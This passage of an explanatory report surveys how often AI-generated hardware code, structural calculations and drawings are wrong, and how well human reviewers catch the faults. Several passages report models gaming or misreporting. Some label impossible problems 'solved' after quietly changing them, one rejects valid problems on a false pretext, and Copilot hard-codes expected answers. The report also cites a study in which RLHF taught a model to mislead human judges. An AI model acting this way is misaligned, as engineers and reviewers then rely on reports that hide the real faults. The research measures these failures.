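*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) attributes 306 faulty designs either to the model misinterpreting the specification or to the model interpreting it correctly but lacking RTL-specific knowledge. The adder's error is of the second type, because the same logic would be correct in Python, where integers have no fixed bit width.

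### How much does a passed testbench prove?

Real testbenches can be as weak as the one in this example. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) planted small faults in 46 of RTLLM's 50 reference designs and counted how many the benchmark's own testbenches caught. The median testbench caught 74 percent of its planted faults, but all the testbenches together caught only 56.8 percent, because those for the larger designs did worse. Bhadra's software planted one fault in RTLLM's 8-bit adder, which inverted the sum, and the testbench still passed the design.

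These catch rates allow a rough estimate of how many passing designs are wrong. When GPT-5.6-sol answered each RTLLM problem in a single call, all its designs compiled and 26 percent failed simulation. If the testbenches catch real faults as often as planted ones and never reject a correct design, about 12 percent of the designs that passed would be wrong at a catch rate of 74 percent, and about 27 percent at a catch rate of 56.8 percent. This range happens to be close to the estimates for software patches, but neither assumption is safe. An AI's mistakes may be easier or harder to trigger than planted faults, and some planted changes may not alter the circuit's behaviour, which would make the measured catch rates too low.

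Testbenches also reject correct designs. One of RTLLM's reference designs, a divider, fails its own testbench. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) inspected the failures in a collection of 120 supposedly faulty modules and found that six behaved just like their references. These six had failed only because of details of the simulation, such as an explicit delay in the code.

The proof-based test mentioned at the start does not depend on guesses about planted faults. For *NotSoTiny* (2025), Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues collected designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that puts many people's small circuits on a shared chip. They removed one module at a time, 1,114 in all, and asked a model to recreate each from the surrounding code. They then compared grades from the project's own testbench with grades from equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that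 two circuits always produce the same outputs.

In a comparison of three models, valid Verilog passed the testbenches 95 to 97 percent of the time. Qwen3-Coder, the best of the 11 open models in the full test, wrote valid Verilog for 86.8 percent of the tasks, but the software proved equivalence for 23.4 percent of them. If Qwen3-Coder's valid modules passed the testbenches at the same rate, about 72 percent of those that passed were not proved equivalent.

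Much of this gap comes from weak testbenches, which a module can pass even when almost all of its behavior is wrong. The median project had only one assertion (an explicit check of a result), and its tests exercised about 67 percent of the design.

Still, 72 percent is too high an estimate of the fault rate. The models had no written specification, so they had to guess any behaviour that wasn't clear from the surrounding code. A missing proof is also weaker evidence than a counterexample, since the software can fail to prove that a correct module is equivalent to the original if the two are structured differently. Ghorab and colleagues screened out tasks where the software could not match the original module with itself, but that is the easiest comparison to prove. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

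### After simulation

Xiong and colleagues followed the designs that passed simulation through the remaining steps. For the figures below, GPT-5.6-sol ran as an agent that could use compiler messages to repair its code but was not given the test results. The last column counts designs that passed simulation again after synthesis, when the simulator ran the gates instead of the original code.

| Benchmark | Problems | Passed simulation | Then synthesised | Still passed as gates |
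|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 156 | 147 | 147 | 142 |
| RTLLM | 50 | 37 | 36 | 30 |
| ResBench | 56 | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| CVDP | 168 | 84 | 75 | 25 |

The losses on ResBench, a set of arithmetic and signal-processing circuits, were mostly designs that failed to synthesise, and nearly all the rest still worked as gates. When the same model wrote its circuits in a stricter language that Xiong and colleagues developed, every design that passed simulation also synthesised. The problem was therefore probably in how the model wrote the code, perhaps in constructs that the open-source synthesis tool does not support. On CVDP, about 70 percent of the designs that passed simulation failed at gate level whichever language the model used, so the failures may come from the test set-up as much as from the circuits. The five losses on VerilogEval and the six on RTLLM are more likely to include designs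 whose simulation was misleading.

Synthesis failures seem to be rare on simpler problems. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, collected 32,320 attempts by 32 models at VerilogEval and RTLLM problems. Only 195, or 0.6 percent, parsed but failed synthesis. The researchers ran synthesis before the testbench, so some of the 195 might also have failed simulation. These failures also add little work for a reviewer, because the synthesis software stops with an error message.

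A circuit can also synthesise and work but be larger or slower than it should be. Fu and colleagues score each working design against an expert's version. They average the ratios of the design's area and delay to the expert's, add a small penalty for extra warnings, and divide 100 by the result. Scores are capped at 100, and a circuit with twice the area and the same delay scores 67. GPT-4.1 solved 76.7 percent of the problems but scored only 62.8 overall, and Fu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that pass rates overstate how ready the designs are for hardware. However, the overall score gives complex circuits more weight, and GPT-4.1's solve rate with the same weighting is 66.7 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from its failures on harder problems, and little comes from inefficient circuits.

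A generated circuit can be logically correct and still use far more area and power than it needs. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) tested ten designs, including a controller written by a version of Claude that equivalence checking confirmed as correct. It needed 6,794 logic cells, against 1,176 in the reference, and used about three times the power. A controller from another model, RTLCoder, needed only 899 cells. Claude's multiplier was also correct, but it met its 10-nanosecond timing target with only 0.41 nanoseconds to spare, compared with 2.35 for the reference. These are faults only if the specification limits area or power, or requires a larger timing margin. Specifications for commercial chips usually do, so the reviewer has to read the synthesis and timing reports as well as the simulation results.

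### Circuits that work but are insecure

A circuit can pass an ordinary testbench and still be insecure, because security depends largely on what the circuit must never do, and functional tests rarely cover that. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a configuration register that should lock after its first write. The AI-written code passes the read and write tests, but a second route into the register, meant for direct memory access, does not check the lock, so an attacker can change the settings through that route.

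HardSecBench has 924 tasks built around 76 known types of security weakness. About two thirds of the tasks are in Verilog, and the rest are in C and cover the low-level software that controls hardware. The model is given only the functional requirements. Separate tests then check whether its code meets those requirements and whether it includes the protections that a secure design should have.

| Model, single attempt | Functional checks passed | Security checks passed |
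|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.7% | 37.5% |

Up to five rounds of feedback on functional problems raised Gemini 3 Pro's functional score to 97.7 percent but its security score only to 46.1 percent. Fixing functional problems evidently does little to improve security. A general reminder about security helped several of the commercial models, and naming the type of weakness helped them more. These models can apparently produce many of the protections but leave them out unless asked.

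These percentages count checks, not designs. A design that fails even one of its security checks is insecure, so the share of insecure designs could be higher than 60 percent. However, the models never saw the security requirements, and a reasonable engineer might also leave some of the missing protections out of a small module. A missing defence against physical tampering may not be a fault, though a lock that anyone can bypass is one on almost any reading. The comparison between models may also be biased, because Gemini 3 Pro generated the benchmark's tasks and tests and then got the highest score. Experts checked a random sample of 100 tasks and found them largely sound.

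Gadde and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that about 60 percent of 60,000 AI-generated circuits contained known weaknesses. Their study used much weaker models and a different method, so comparing that figure with the HardSecBench scores can't show whether security has improved or declined. The newer results do show that models have improved much faster at producing working circuits than at adding protections that nobody requested.

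### Analogue circuits and circuit boards

These figures are all for digital hardware or the software that controls it, and they do not apply to analogue circuits or circuit boards. Fu and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude analogue design from their evaluation.

An analogue circuit such as an amplifier has to meet numerical targets for gain, noise and power. Engineers simulate it at several temperatures and supply voltages, and with small manufacturing variations, because a design may meet every target under one set of conditions and miss one under another. There is no standard testbench, so "passed simulation" means only that the circuit met the targets somebody chose under the conditions they tried.

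A circuit-board schematic shows how to connect components, most of which are bought from other companies. Design software can flag an unconnected pin or two outputs wired together. Unless someone has entered each component's limits, it usually cannot detect that the schematic supplies 5 volts to a chip that needs 3.3, or that a capacitor is too small for its regulator. Those limits are in the components' data sheets, and a reviewer has to check the schematic against them part by part.

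## How often are AI-generated structural calculations and drawings wrong?

Suppose someone asks an AI system to check a steel beam that spans 8 m between pinned supports, which hold up its ends but let them rotate. The beam carries a factored load of 20 kN per metre, which is the expected load multiplied by safety factors. For an evenly loaded beam with pinned ends, the largest bending moment is

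*M* = *wL*²/8 = 20 × 8²/8 = 160 kNm

The AI system assumes that the ends are fixed against rotation, so it uses *wL*²/12, gets about 107 kNm, and approves a section that can resist 130 kNm. By this calculation the section is working at 82 percent of its strength, but it is actually overloaded by 23 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a wrong assumption. A quick equilibrium check won't reveal the error, because each support carries 80 kN under either assumption. A reviewer can find it by checking how the beam joins its columns, but that detail is often on another drawing. The error may also stay hidden once the beam is in use. If the safety factors average 1.4, the heaviest expected load is about 14.3 kN per metre, and the beam can carry 16.25. It will probably stand, but with a margin of 14 percent instead of 40.

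The studies below tested AI models on set tasks, and the results vary widely with the task. The best current models rarely fail on textbook mechanics, but they get only about half of the changed values right when they adapt a drawing to new dimensions. None of the studies measured how often such errors occur in calculations that firms submit for checking.

### Wrong assumptions are more common than wrong sums

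The most useful breakdown of design errors comes from models that are now old. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, presented ENGDESIGN, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields of engineering. Simulations and test scripts grade each design. The researchers read the failed attempts of three models and sorted the errors into five main categories. For two of the models the shares were:

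| Category | Meaning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The model lacks the engineering knowledge the task needs | 31.9% | 30.7% |
| Constraint violation | The design breaks a stated limit | 31.9% | 36.0% |
| Over-reliance on prior knowledge | The model applies a textbook solution without adapting it | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Hallucination | The model invents an equation or parameter | 12.4% | 13.2% |
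| Computation | The method is right and the arithmetic or algebra is wrong | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The third model, o4-mini, had the largest share of computation errors, at 9 percent. Wrongly assuming that the beam had fixed ends would probably count as over-reliance on prior knowledge, since *wL*²/12 is the correct formula for a beam that does. These shares cover all nine fields. Only 13 of the tasks were structural, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best pass rate on them, at 50 percent.

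Current models do much better on set problems. Yang and Wang, whose beam with the impossible gauge reading appeared earlier, also tested 13 models on ordinary solvable problems. Eleven models solved at least 45 of 52 single-topic mechanics problems, and four solved all 52. On 25 harder problems, which combine effects that textbooks treat separately, GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13, and in seven of its 12 failures the answer matched the result of a known textbook shortcut. Four of those seven came from a formula that covers only one of the shapes in which a curved strip can buckle.

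These problems give the supports, loads and material, which an engineer on a real job has to establish first. So a model that solves every problem could still make the mistake in the beam example.

In a study reported in STRUCTURE magazine, Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University gave GPT-5, an earlier model, five drawings of statically indeterminate structures, in which equilibrium alone does not determine the forces. GPT-5 attempted each problem three times independently, and they compared its answers with hand calculations. When the results disagreed, they checked the hand calculation by another method. GPT-5 read the lengths, loads and supports correctly from the drawings, chose a classical method and wrote a program to apply it. But its answers were often wrong, sometimes by a lot, and sometimes on a problem it had solved correctly in another attempt.

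An engineer can expose that sort of instability by running the calculation again. Repetition helps much less if the model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement between runs shows only that the model is consistent. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 multiple-choice questions about basic mechanics, 100 times each. It was right in 76 percent of the 2,000 trials. It never answered three of the questions correctly, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

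AI can make wrong assumptions even on simple tasks. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3 70B, an open model that was modest even at the time, for the support forces of simple beams, running each case 500 times. With one point load on a beam supported at both ends, the model was right 87 percent of the time on average. With a combination of loads on a beam that extended past its support, its success rate fell below 10 percent in some positions. In one wrong answer, the model assumed that two supports shared a load equally, although the load was directly above one of them. The same model was right more than 99 percent of the time when it wrote input for a structural solver, which did the calculation.

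### Problems that have no answer

Some calculation requests should be refused because the situation they describe cannot exist. Yang and Wang tested this between September 28 and October 1, 2026, with 30 pairs of problems. Each pair has a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or premise. The impossible versions include a beam loaded beyond collapse, a turbine disk spun faster than its bursting speed, and a shrink-fitted disk described as still tight after a test that would have loosened it. The researchers solved each problem by two independent methods and used OpenSees, a separate structural analysis program, to confirm every planted flaw in three of the five types of problem.

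The 14 models received no warning in their instructions that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer. The table compares rejections with results on the 25 harder solvable problems.

| Model | Solvable problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
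|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

A model's skill at solving problems is only loosely related to its willingness to reject impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Claude Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones. A rejection also doesn't always mean that the model found the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, and its only stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

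The 12 misses by recent models mentioned earlier came from Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. In 11 of them, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem but still reported "solved". AI raters judged whether a reply stated the flaw, and no human expert checked their judgments. Separate numerical checks did confirm that the answers fitted a corrected problem.

A reviewer who looks only at a table of results will miss the warning, as will a program that reads only the status. Reading the other structured fields would reveal the correction in six of the 11 replies, which mentioned it in the field for the model's reasons. The other five mentioned it only in the surrounding prose.

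Even a reader who sees the warning has to decide whether the correction was right. Eight of the 11 cases involved the beam on a bed that can push but not pull, where the model ignored the gauge reading and relied on the stated mechanics. That is sensible in an exam, but on a building site the gauge may well be right and the assumption about the bed wrong. The model would then have discarded the only evidence of the real problem.

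The results also varied widely between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fresh run about a day later with the same prompts and model name. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its answers vary that much. A firm that tested the model only in the best run would have measured a miss rate of about 3 percent, compared with 60 percent in the later run.

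When the researchers changed the reply format by replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. Sonnet 5, with fewer completed runs, went from 0 of 16 to 15 of 16. But Opus 4.8 then solved 19 of the valid problems instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29, so anyone who adopts the new format should test it on valid problems too.

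### Beams loaded past a known limit

In a companion study, Yang and Wang examined whether models miss impossible loads because they cannot calculate the limit accurately enough. They set beam loads and disk speeds between 0.01 and 30 percent away from the point of collapse or bursting, and tested 12 models in 4,860 calls. In separate questions, they asked for the limit itself.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10 to 30 percent beyond their collapse limit, rejecting only 1, 0 and 2 of 20 overloaded beams in the main test. Inaccurate calculation does not explain this, because the models' typical error in calculating the limit was at most 0.014 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks they received, including those only 0.01 percent over the limit, and raised no false alarms.

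The three weaker models gave 74 answers to impossible problems they should have rejected. In 27 of these, the reply stated that the load was over the limit, or gave a limit below the load, but still reported "solved". Another 29 answers fitted a different structure from the one described. Most of the 29 concerned a beam whose two spans have different cross-sections and meet over a middle support. In standard theory, the weaker section governs at that support, but the models used the stronger one, which would make most of the impossible loads possible.

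The problem text did not state the rule about the weaker section, but the models followed it on valid beams and departed from it only where using the stronger section made an impossible problem solvable. This suggests that they did not simply misread the problem. A reviewer should be particularly suspicious of an unstated assumption if the design would fail without it, as with the assumption of fixed ends in the opening example. Stating the rule and declaring the data exact helped only a little, with Opus 5 rejecting 5 of the 20 overloaded beams instead of none.

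In a test on new designs, it worked much better to ask only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed without failing. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, including 21 that it had accepted when asked for a full set of answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 of its impossible beams. Neither raised a false alarm. GPT-6-Luna, the third model in this test, caught only 14 of 20 impossible disks, so the question is not a reliable safeguard for every model. Still, it is quick enough to be worth asking before anyone requests the full calculation.

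Giving Opus 5 a programming tool made no detectable difference. For 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its code printed a limit below the stated load.

### From a description to a model of the structure

Engineers do most structural analysis with software that needs a model of the structure's nodes, members, supports, materials and loads. An AI agent can write the input for this software, which then does the arithmetic. This removes most computation errors, but the agent must still define the structure correctly.

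*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 50 analysis tasks, mostly involving common structures such as frames, trusses and continuous beams. Each model attempted every task three times. With only general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87 percent of runs, but it matched the reference in only 25 percent of all runs. About seven in ten of the structural models produced therefore did not match. The matching was strict, so a few of those rejected may have been reasonable alternatives.

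With instructions written for each type of structure and more guidance on validation, the share that matched rose to 84 percent. The best language model, GLM-5.2, completed 97 percent of the tasks correctly from start to finish. The fault rate for the same language models depends heavily on the system around them, so a firm cannot take it from a published score for the language model alone.

When the agents worked from images or CAD files, they recognised the type of structure in 80 percent of cases but built a matching structural model in only 54 percent. A reviewer who checks only that the output shows the requested type of structure, such as a portal frame, can therefore miss errors in the model.

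*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) found similar faults in scripts by GPT-5.2. The commands were valid, but some described the wrong structure, and one script left out nodes needed to assemble the frame. GPT-5.2 failed every problem when it wrote scripts for SAP2000 and ETABS, two commercial analysis programs.

A correct model of the structure can still lead to a poor design. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design simplified whole buildings by choosing the column size, the beams, and the number of walls and cores (the stiff shafts that usually hold lifts and stairs). An agent could use a structural analysis program up to 15 times to check whether a trial design met the code limits. The researchers then applied checks that this feedback had not covered. They simulated the buildings' response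 to wind and recorded earthquakes, and checked the rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth.

OpenAI's Codex agent, running the GLM 5.2 Fast model, was tested on 130 buildings where the choice of layout mattered. Its designs passed the first check, which was meeting the code limits, in 83 percent of attempts, but passed the further checks as well in only 30 percent. This means 64 percent of the designs that passed the first check failed a later one. Some of these failures may not be faults in the sense used here, because codes don't require a simulated earthquake for every building. The beam rule does come from the design codes, and 37.5 percent of the designs that passed the first check broke it. Figures varied for other agents and models, but every system produced designs that passed the first check and broke the beam rule.

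This is the closest structural equivalent to software patches that pass their tests but are wrong. The rate is much higher than the 10 to 20 percent for patches, though the comparison is rough because the buildings were chosen to be difficult and the later checks covered requirements that the agents had received no feedback on.

### Drawings: good readers, poor designers

Construction drawings come in sets, and the same bar or slab may appear on several sheets. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the drawings of real bridges and tunnels in November 2026, using the designers' CAD files as the reference.

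The best model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly answered 93.3 percent of 1,800 questions about single sheets and did slightly better on questions that required several sheets. It also redrew printed pages well, scoring 95.5 out of 100 for matching the lines of the original and 91.7 for the text.

The model did far worse at designing a new sheet. In each of 19 tasks, it received an existing sheet, the rest of the set and some new dimensions, such as a slab that widens from 325 to 350 cm, and had to produce the sheet for the new case. The researchers selected tasks in which every changed value follows from the given information, and counted how many of those values the model got right.

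| Model | Correct | Left at the old value | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 34% | 26% |

In one task, a reinforcing bar in a bridge abutment must be lengthened from 3,430 to 5,042 mm because the concrete cap that contains it becomes wider and skewed. GPT-6 Astra updated three bars correctly but kept the cap rectangular, so it calculated a length of 7,902 mm for a fourth bar that should measure 8,712 mm. It left another bar unchanged, and every total in the schedule was wrong.

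A reviewer can find a value that was wrongly left unchanged fairly easily, by comparing the new sheet with the old one and checking whether each unchanged value should have changed. The wrong length is harder to find because 7,902 mm is new, plausible and consistent with the rectangular cap in the drawing. The reviewer has to recalculate the length from the shape of the abutment. GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer values right than the newer models, but more of its errors were values left unchanged, which are easier to find.

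An overall score for the page can hide this. Zheng and colleagues also graded each new sheet by how closely it resembled the designer's, and found that an unchanged copy of the old sheet would have scored 6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's work. Most of a sheet stays the same from one case to the next, so a model can score well on resemblance by changing little. A human reviewer who judges a sheet by its general appearance could also give it too much credit for the parts that didn't need to change.

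The sample of 19 tasks is small, and the grading did not measure safety. Zheng and colleagues compared the sheets with the designers' files and did not check whether the structures would stand up or comply with a code.

### Why two files can print identically

Each line in a CAD file belongs to a named layer, such as "structure outline", "reinforcement" or "dimensions", which lets an engineer select, hide or edit everything of one kind at once. In the benchmark's files, each line also stores its own thickness and style, so the print would look the same even if every reinforcing bar were moved onto the outline layer.

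Zheng and colleagues scored three files that produce the same print but organize their layers differently. The original scored 100, a version with everything on one layer scored 71.8, and a version with the outline and reinforcement layers swapped scored 80.7. When GPT-6 Astra rebuilt printed pages, only about 62 percent of the points it drew in the right place were on the right layer.

A dimension in a CAD file can be an object whose number updates when the geometry changes, or loose lines with a number typed beside them. The two look alike on paper, but if someone later stretches a slab, its typed dimension stays the same.

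Errors that don't show on the print don't matter to a contractor who builds from it, but they do matter to whoever uses the file next. An engineer who hides the outline layer to count the reinforcement will miss any bars that the model put on that layer, even if the print is correct. A reviewer who approves a file for reuse therefore has to open it and inspect the layers and dimensions, in addition to checking the sheet.

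### What no benchmark covers

No benchmark described here tests the complete structural design of a building. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but their agents choose columns, beams, walls and cores without designing the connections. Qin and colleagues leave nonlinear analysis and project-scale work for future work, and each of Yang and Wang's problems covers only one or two components.

This leaves out much of what a human checker worries about. Checkers trace the load path, the route by which a load travels from the floor through beams and columns to the foundations. If a designer moves a column on one floor, the beam beneath it may have to carry a load that isn't shown on any other sheet. Checkers also look at connections, because the bolts between a beam and a column can be too weak even when both members are strong enough. They check the stability of the whole frame too, including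 whether it could sway or buckle sideways and whether it can stand when half built.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the calculation for the beam at the start of this section assumes fixed ends, and the designer responds by specifying rigid connections to match. The beam is now strong enough, but each connection has to resist up to 107 kNm, and an edge column receives a bending moment that its own calculation left out. The beam calculation would pass a check of that member alone, but the fault would have moved to the column.

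## How often do software reviewers catch the faults?

There is no good estimate of how many faults professional reviewers miss in AI-written code. The most direct measurement comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students accepted 30 percent of a small model's wrong programs, and 48 percent after further training had taught the model to pass simple tests.

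Other experiments mostly compare two conditions, such as simple and complex code, to see which makes people accept more faults, repair fewer or spend longer looking. They are better evidence of what makes review fail than of how often it fails.

### Complex code and ready-made revisions

Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 385 participants, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to the code. GitHub users often answer a reviewer's comment with this kind of revision, which others can accept with one click. The code was simple or complex, the revision was correct or incorrect, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label.

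The researchers knew which revisions were correct, so they could distinguish the two kinds of error. They call accepting an incorrect revision "over-compliance" (a miss, in this report's terms) and rejecting a correct one "under-compliance" (a false alarm).

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The study found no good statistical evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it raises mental load and uncertainty, making a ready-made answer more attractive.

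This is bad news for the review of AI-written changes, which were much longer than human-written ones at the company Tran and colleagues studied. A longer change is not necessarily more complex, but it usually gives the reviewer more to keep in mind.

### Does it help to know that an AI wrote the code?

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1 percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9 percent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one. Respondents to another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when these had passed the automated checks. This held for all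 eight types of change in the survey and did not vary with reviewers' experience.

A stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better at telling wrong designs from correct ones. Suppose a reviewer used to accept 45 percent of wrong designs and reject 10 percent of correct ones, and now accepts 40 percent and rejects 20 percent. Acceptance multiplies the odds of a fault by *m* / (1 − *a*), which was 0.45 / 0.90 and is now 0.40 / 0.80. Both equal one half, so an accepted design is as likely to be wrong as before, but the reviewer now rejects twice as many correct designs.

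Rahman and colleagues summarise an older experiment that has the same problem. Its 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, but a lower acceptance rate doesn't show whether the students rejected the faulty ones.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring reviewers' skill. The researchers gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They had chosen their prompts so that Copilot would make mistakes, and the projects contained 12 known faults. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code. They could run it, use a debugger and ask Copilot for help, but could not search the web. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written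 the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised this.

The informed group repaired 57.7 percent of the faults and the other group 44.6 percent. The informed participants also searched more and reported a higher mental workload. A participant may notice a fault and then run out of time or repair it badly, so the remaining 42 and 55 percent are not quite miss rates. There is no false alarm rate, because every routine they had to check contained a fault.

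*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study, found that labelling code as AI-generated changed how long reviewers looked at it but not how they read it. The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one.

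Participants looked at code for longer when it was labelled as AI-generated, especially if it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest close reading. The label made no credible difference to the length of these jumps, although many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults to make the task realistic, but the researchers did not measure how many participants found.

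These seemingly contradictory results can all be true because the studies measured different things. A reviewer can spend another 15 seconds on a passage and still reach the same verdict. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. This is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because people keep looking at a bug after finding it.

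The label was also more useful to Tang and colleagues' participants because it was true and Copilot at the time made peculiar mistakes. In one routine it hard-coded the expected answers to the sample problem, and in another it gave a lion feathers. Someone who knows that an AI wrote the code may recognise such oddities as mistakes instead of looking for a hidden reason. The hard-coded numbers puzzled four participants, one of whom at first suspected that they had some special meaning. In the other two experiments the researchers assigned the labels themselves, so the labels did not indicate which mistakes to expect.

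Finally, Singh and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size. Only participants who received an incorrect revision could accept one. If about half of the 385 participants received one, split evenly between the two labels, a true difference of 13 percentage points would reach statistical significance less than half the time. Their result rules out a very large effect of the label, but not the improvement Tang and colleagues found.

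So a label probably helps most when it tells reviewers what to look for. In the eye-tracking study, 12 of the 32 participants changed what they looked for in labelled code. Of these, those with more trust in AI expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those with less trust checked the logic. The less trusting group probably had the better approach, because most of the sampled faults that got past the original tests in the SWE-ABS study were errors of logic or overlooked cases.

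### What paid reviewers found in 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of AI critics, includes a human baseline from experienced programmers who had more time. To train CriticGPT, a model for pointing out faults in code, the researchers paid contractors to insert faults into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each inserted fault as if reporting it in a review, and this description became the reference standard. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to make the fault subtler if the critic caught it every time, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

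One of the paper's examples is a function that should return a list of *n* separate empty lists:

```python
# Before
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# After a contractor inserted a fault
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The second version, which is shorter and looks equivalent, creates a single list and refers to it *n* times, so an item added to one entry appears in all of them. It still passes a test that compares `n_lists(3)` with three empty lists.

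Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Even so, they caught substantially fewer of the inserted faults than CriticGPT or the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The paper gives the human catch rate only as a bar in a chart, without a number. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the faults.

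This baseline is hard to apply to faults that a model makes by itself. People found the inserted faults harder to catch than ChatGPT's own mistakes, but a human rater had already caught every mistake in that second set, so it was bound to be easier. Neither set is a fair sample of the faults in ChatGPT's code, and both leave out the ones that nobody noticed.

To apply a firmer standard of correctness, the researchers also collected pairs of AI-written solutions to difficult programming problems, in which one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder. By generating enough solutions, the researchers could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart at all. A developer who asks an AI for many attempts and keeps the most convincing one may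 accidentally select a wrong solution that is similarly hard to detect.

### Reviews of human-written code

Reviewers had similar trouble with human-written code long before AI agents. According to research that Khojah and colleagues cite, only about 15 percent of the changes that developers make in response to a review correct how the program behaves. The rest improve its structure or documentation. This figure doesn't measure how many faults reviewers catch, but it does mean that a long list of review comments is weak evidence that anyone checked the logic.

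People also tend to find the faults they have in mind. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an experiment in which some participants could see an existing review comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider. They were more likely to find another bug of that type elsewhere in the code, and no less likely to find other types of bugs. Many of the reviewers who missed a bug of that type without the comment must therefore have been able to find it. If this carries over to AI-written code, a short list of a particular model's typical faults could be more useful than a label saying only that an AI wrote the code.

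Attention also seems to fade over the course of a review. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a blog post that reanalyses data from real reviews, estimates that each file received 16 percent fewer comments than the one before. At that rate, the fifth file would get about half as many as the first. The post calls its model a rough guide, and later files may need fewer comments. Still, the pattern fits other evidence, discussed in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), that reviewers do better on small changes.

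A fault doesn't seem to slow the reader down either. In an eye-tracking experiment on code comprehension that Khojah and colleagues describe, people spent about as long on logically incorrect code as on correct code, but they looked longer at deeply nested code. Reviewers apparently slow down when code is hard to read, so wrong code that is easy to read may get no more attention than correct code.

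### Why convincing faults get through

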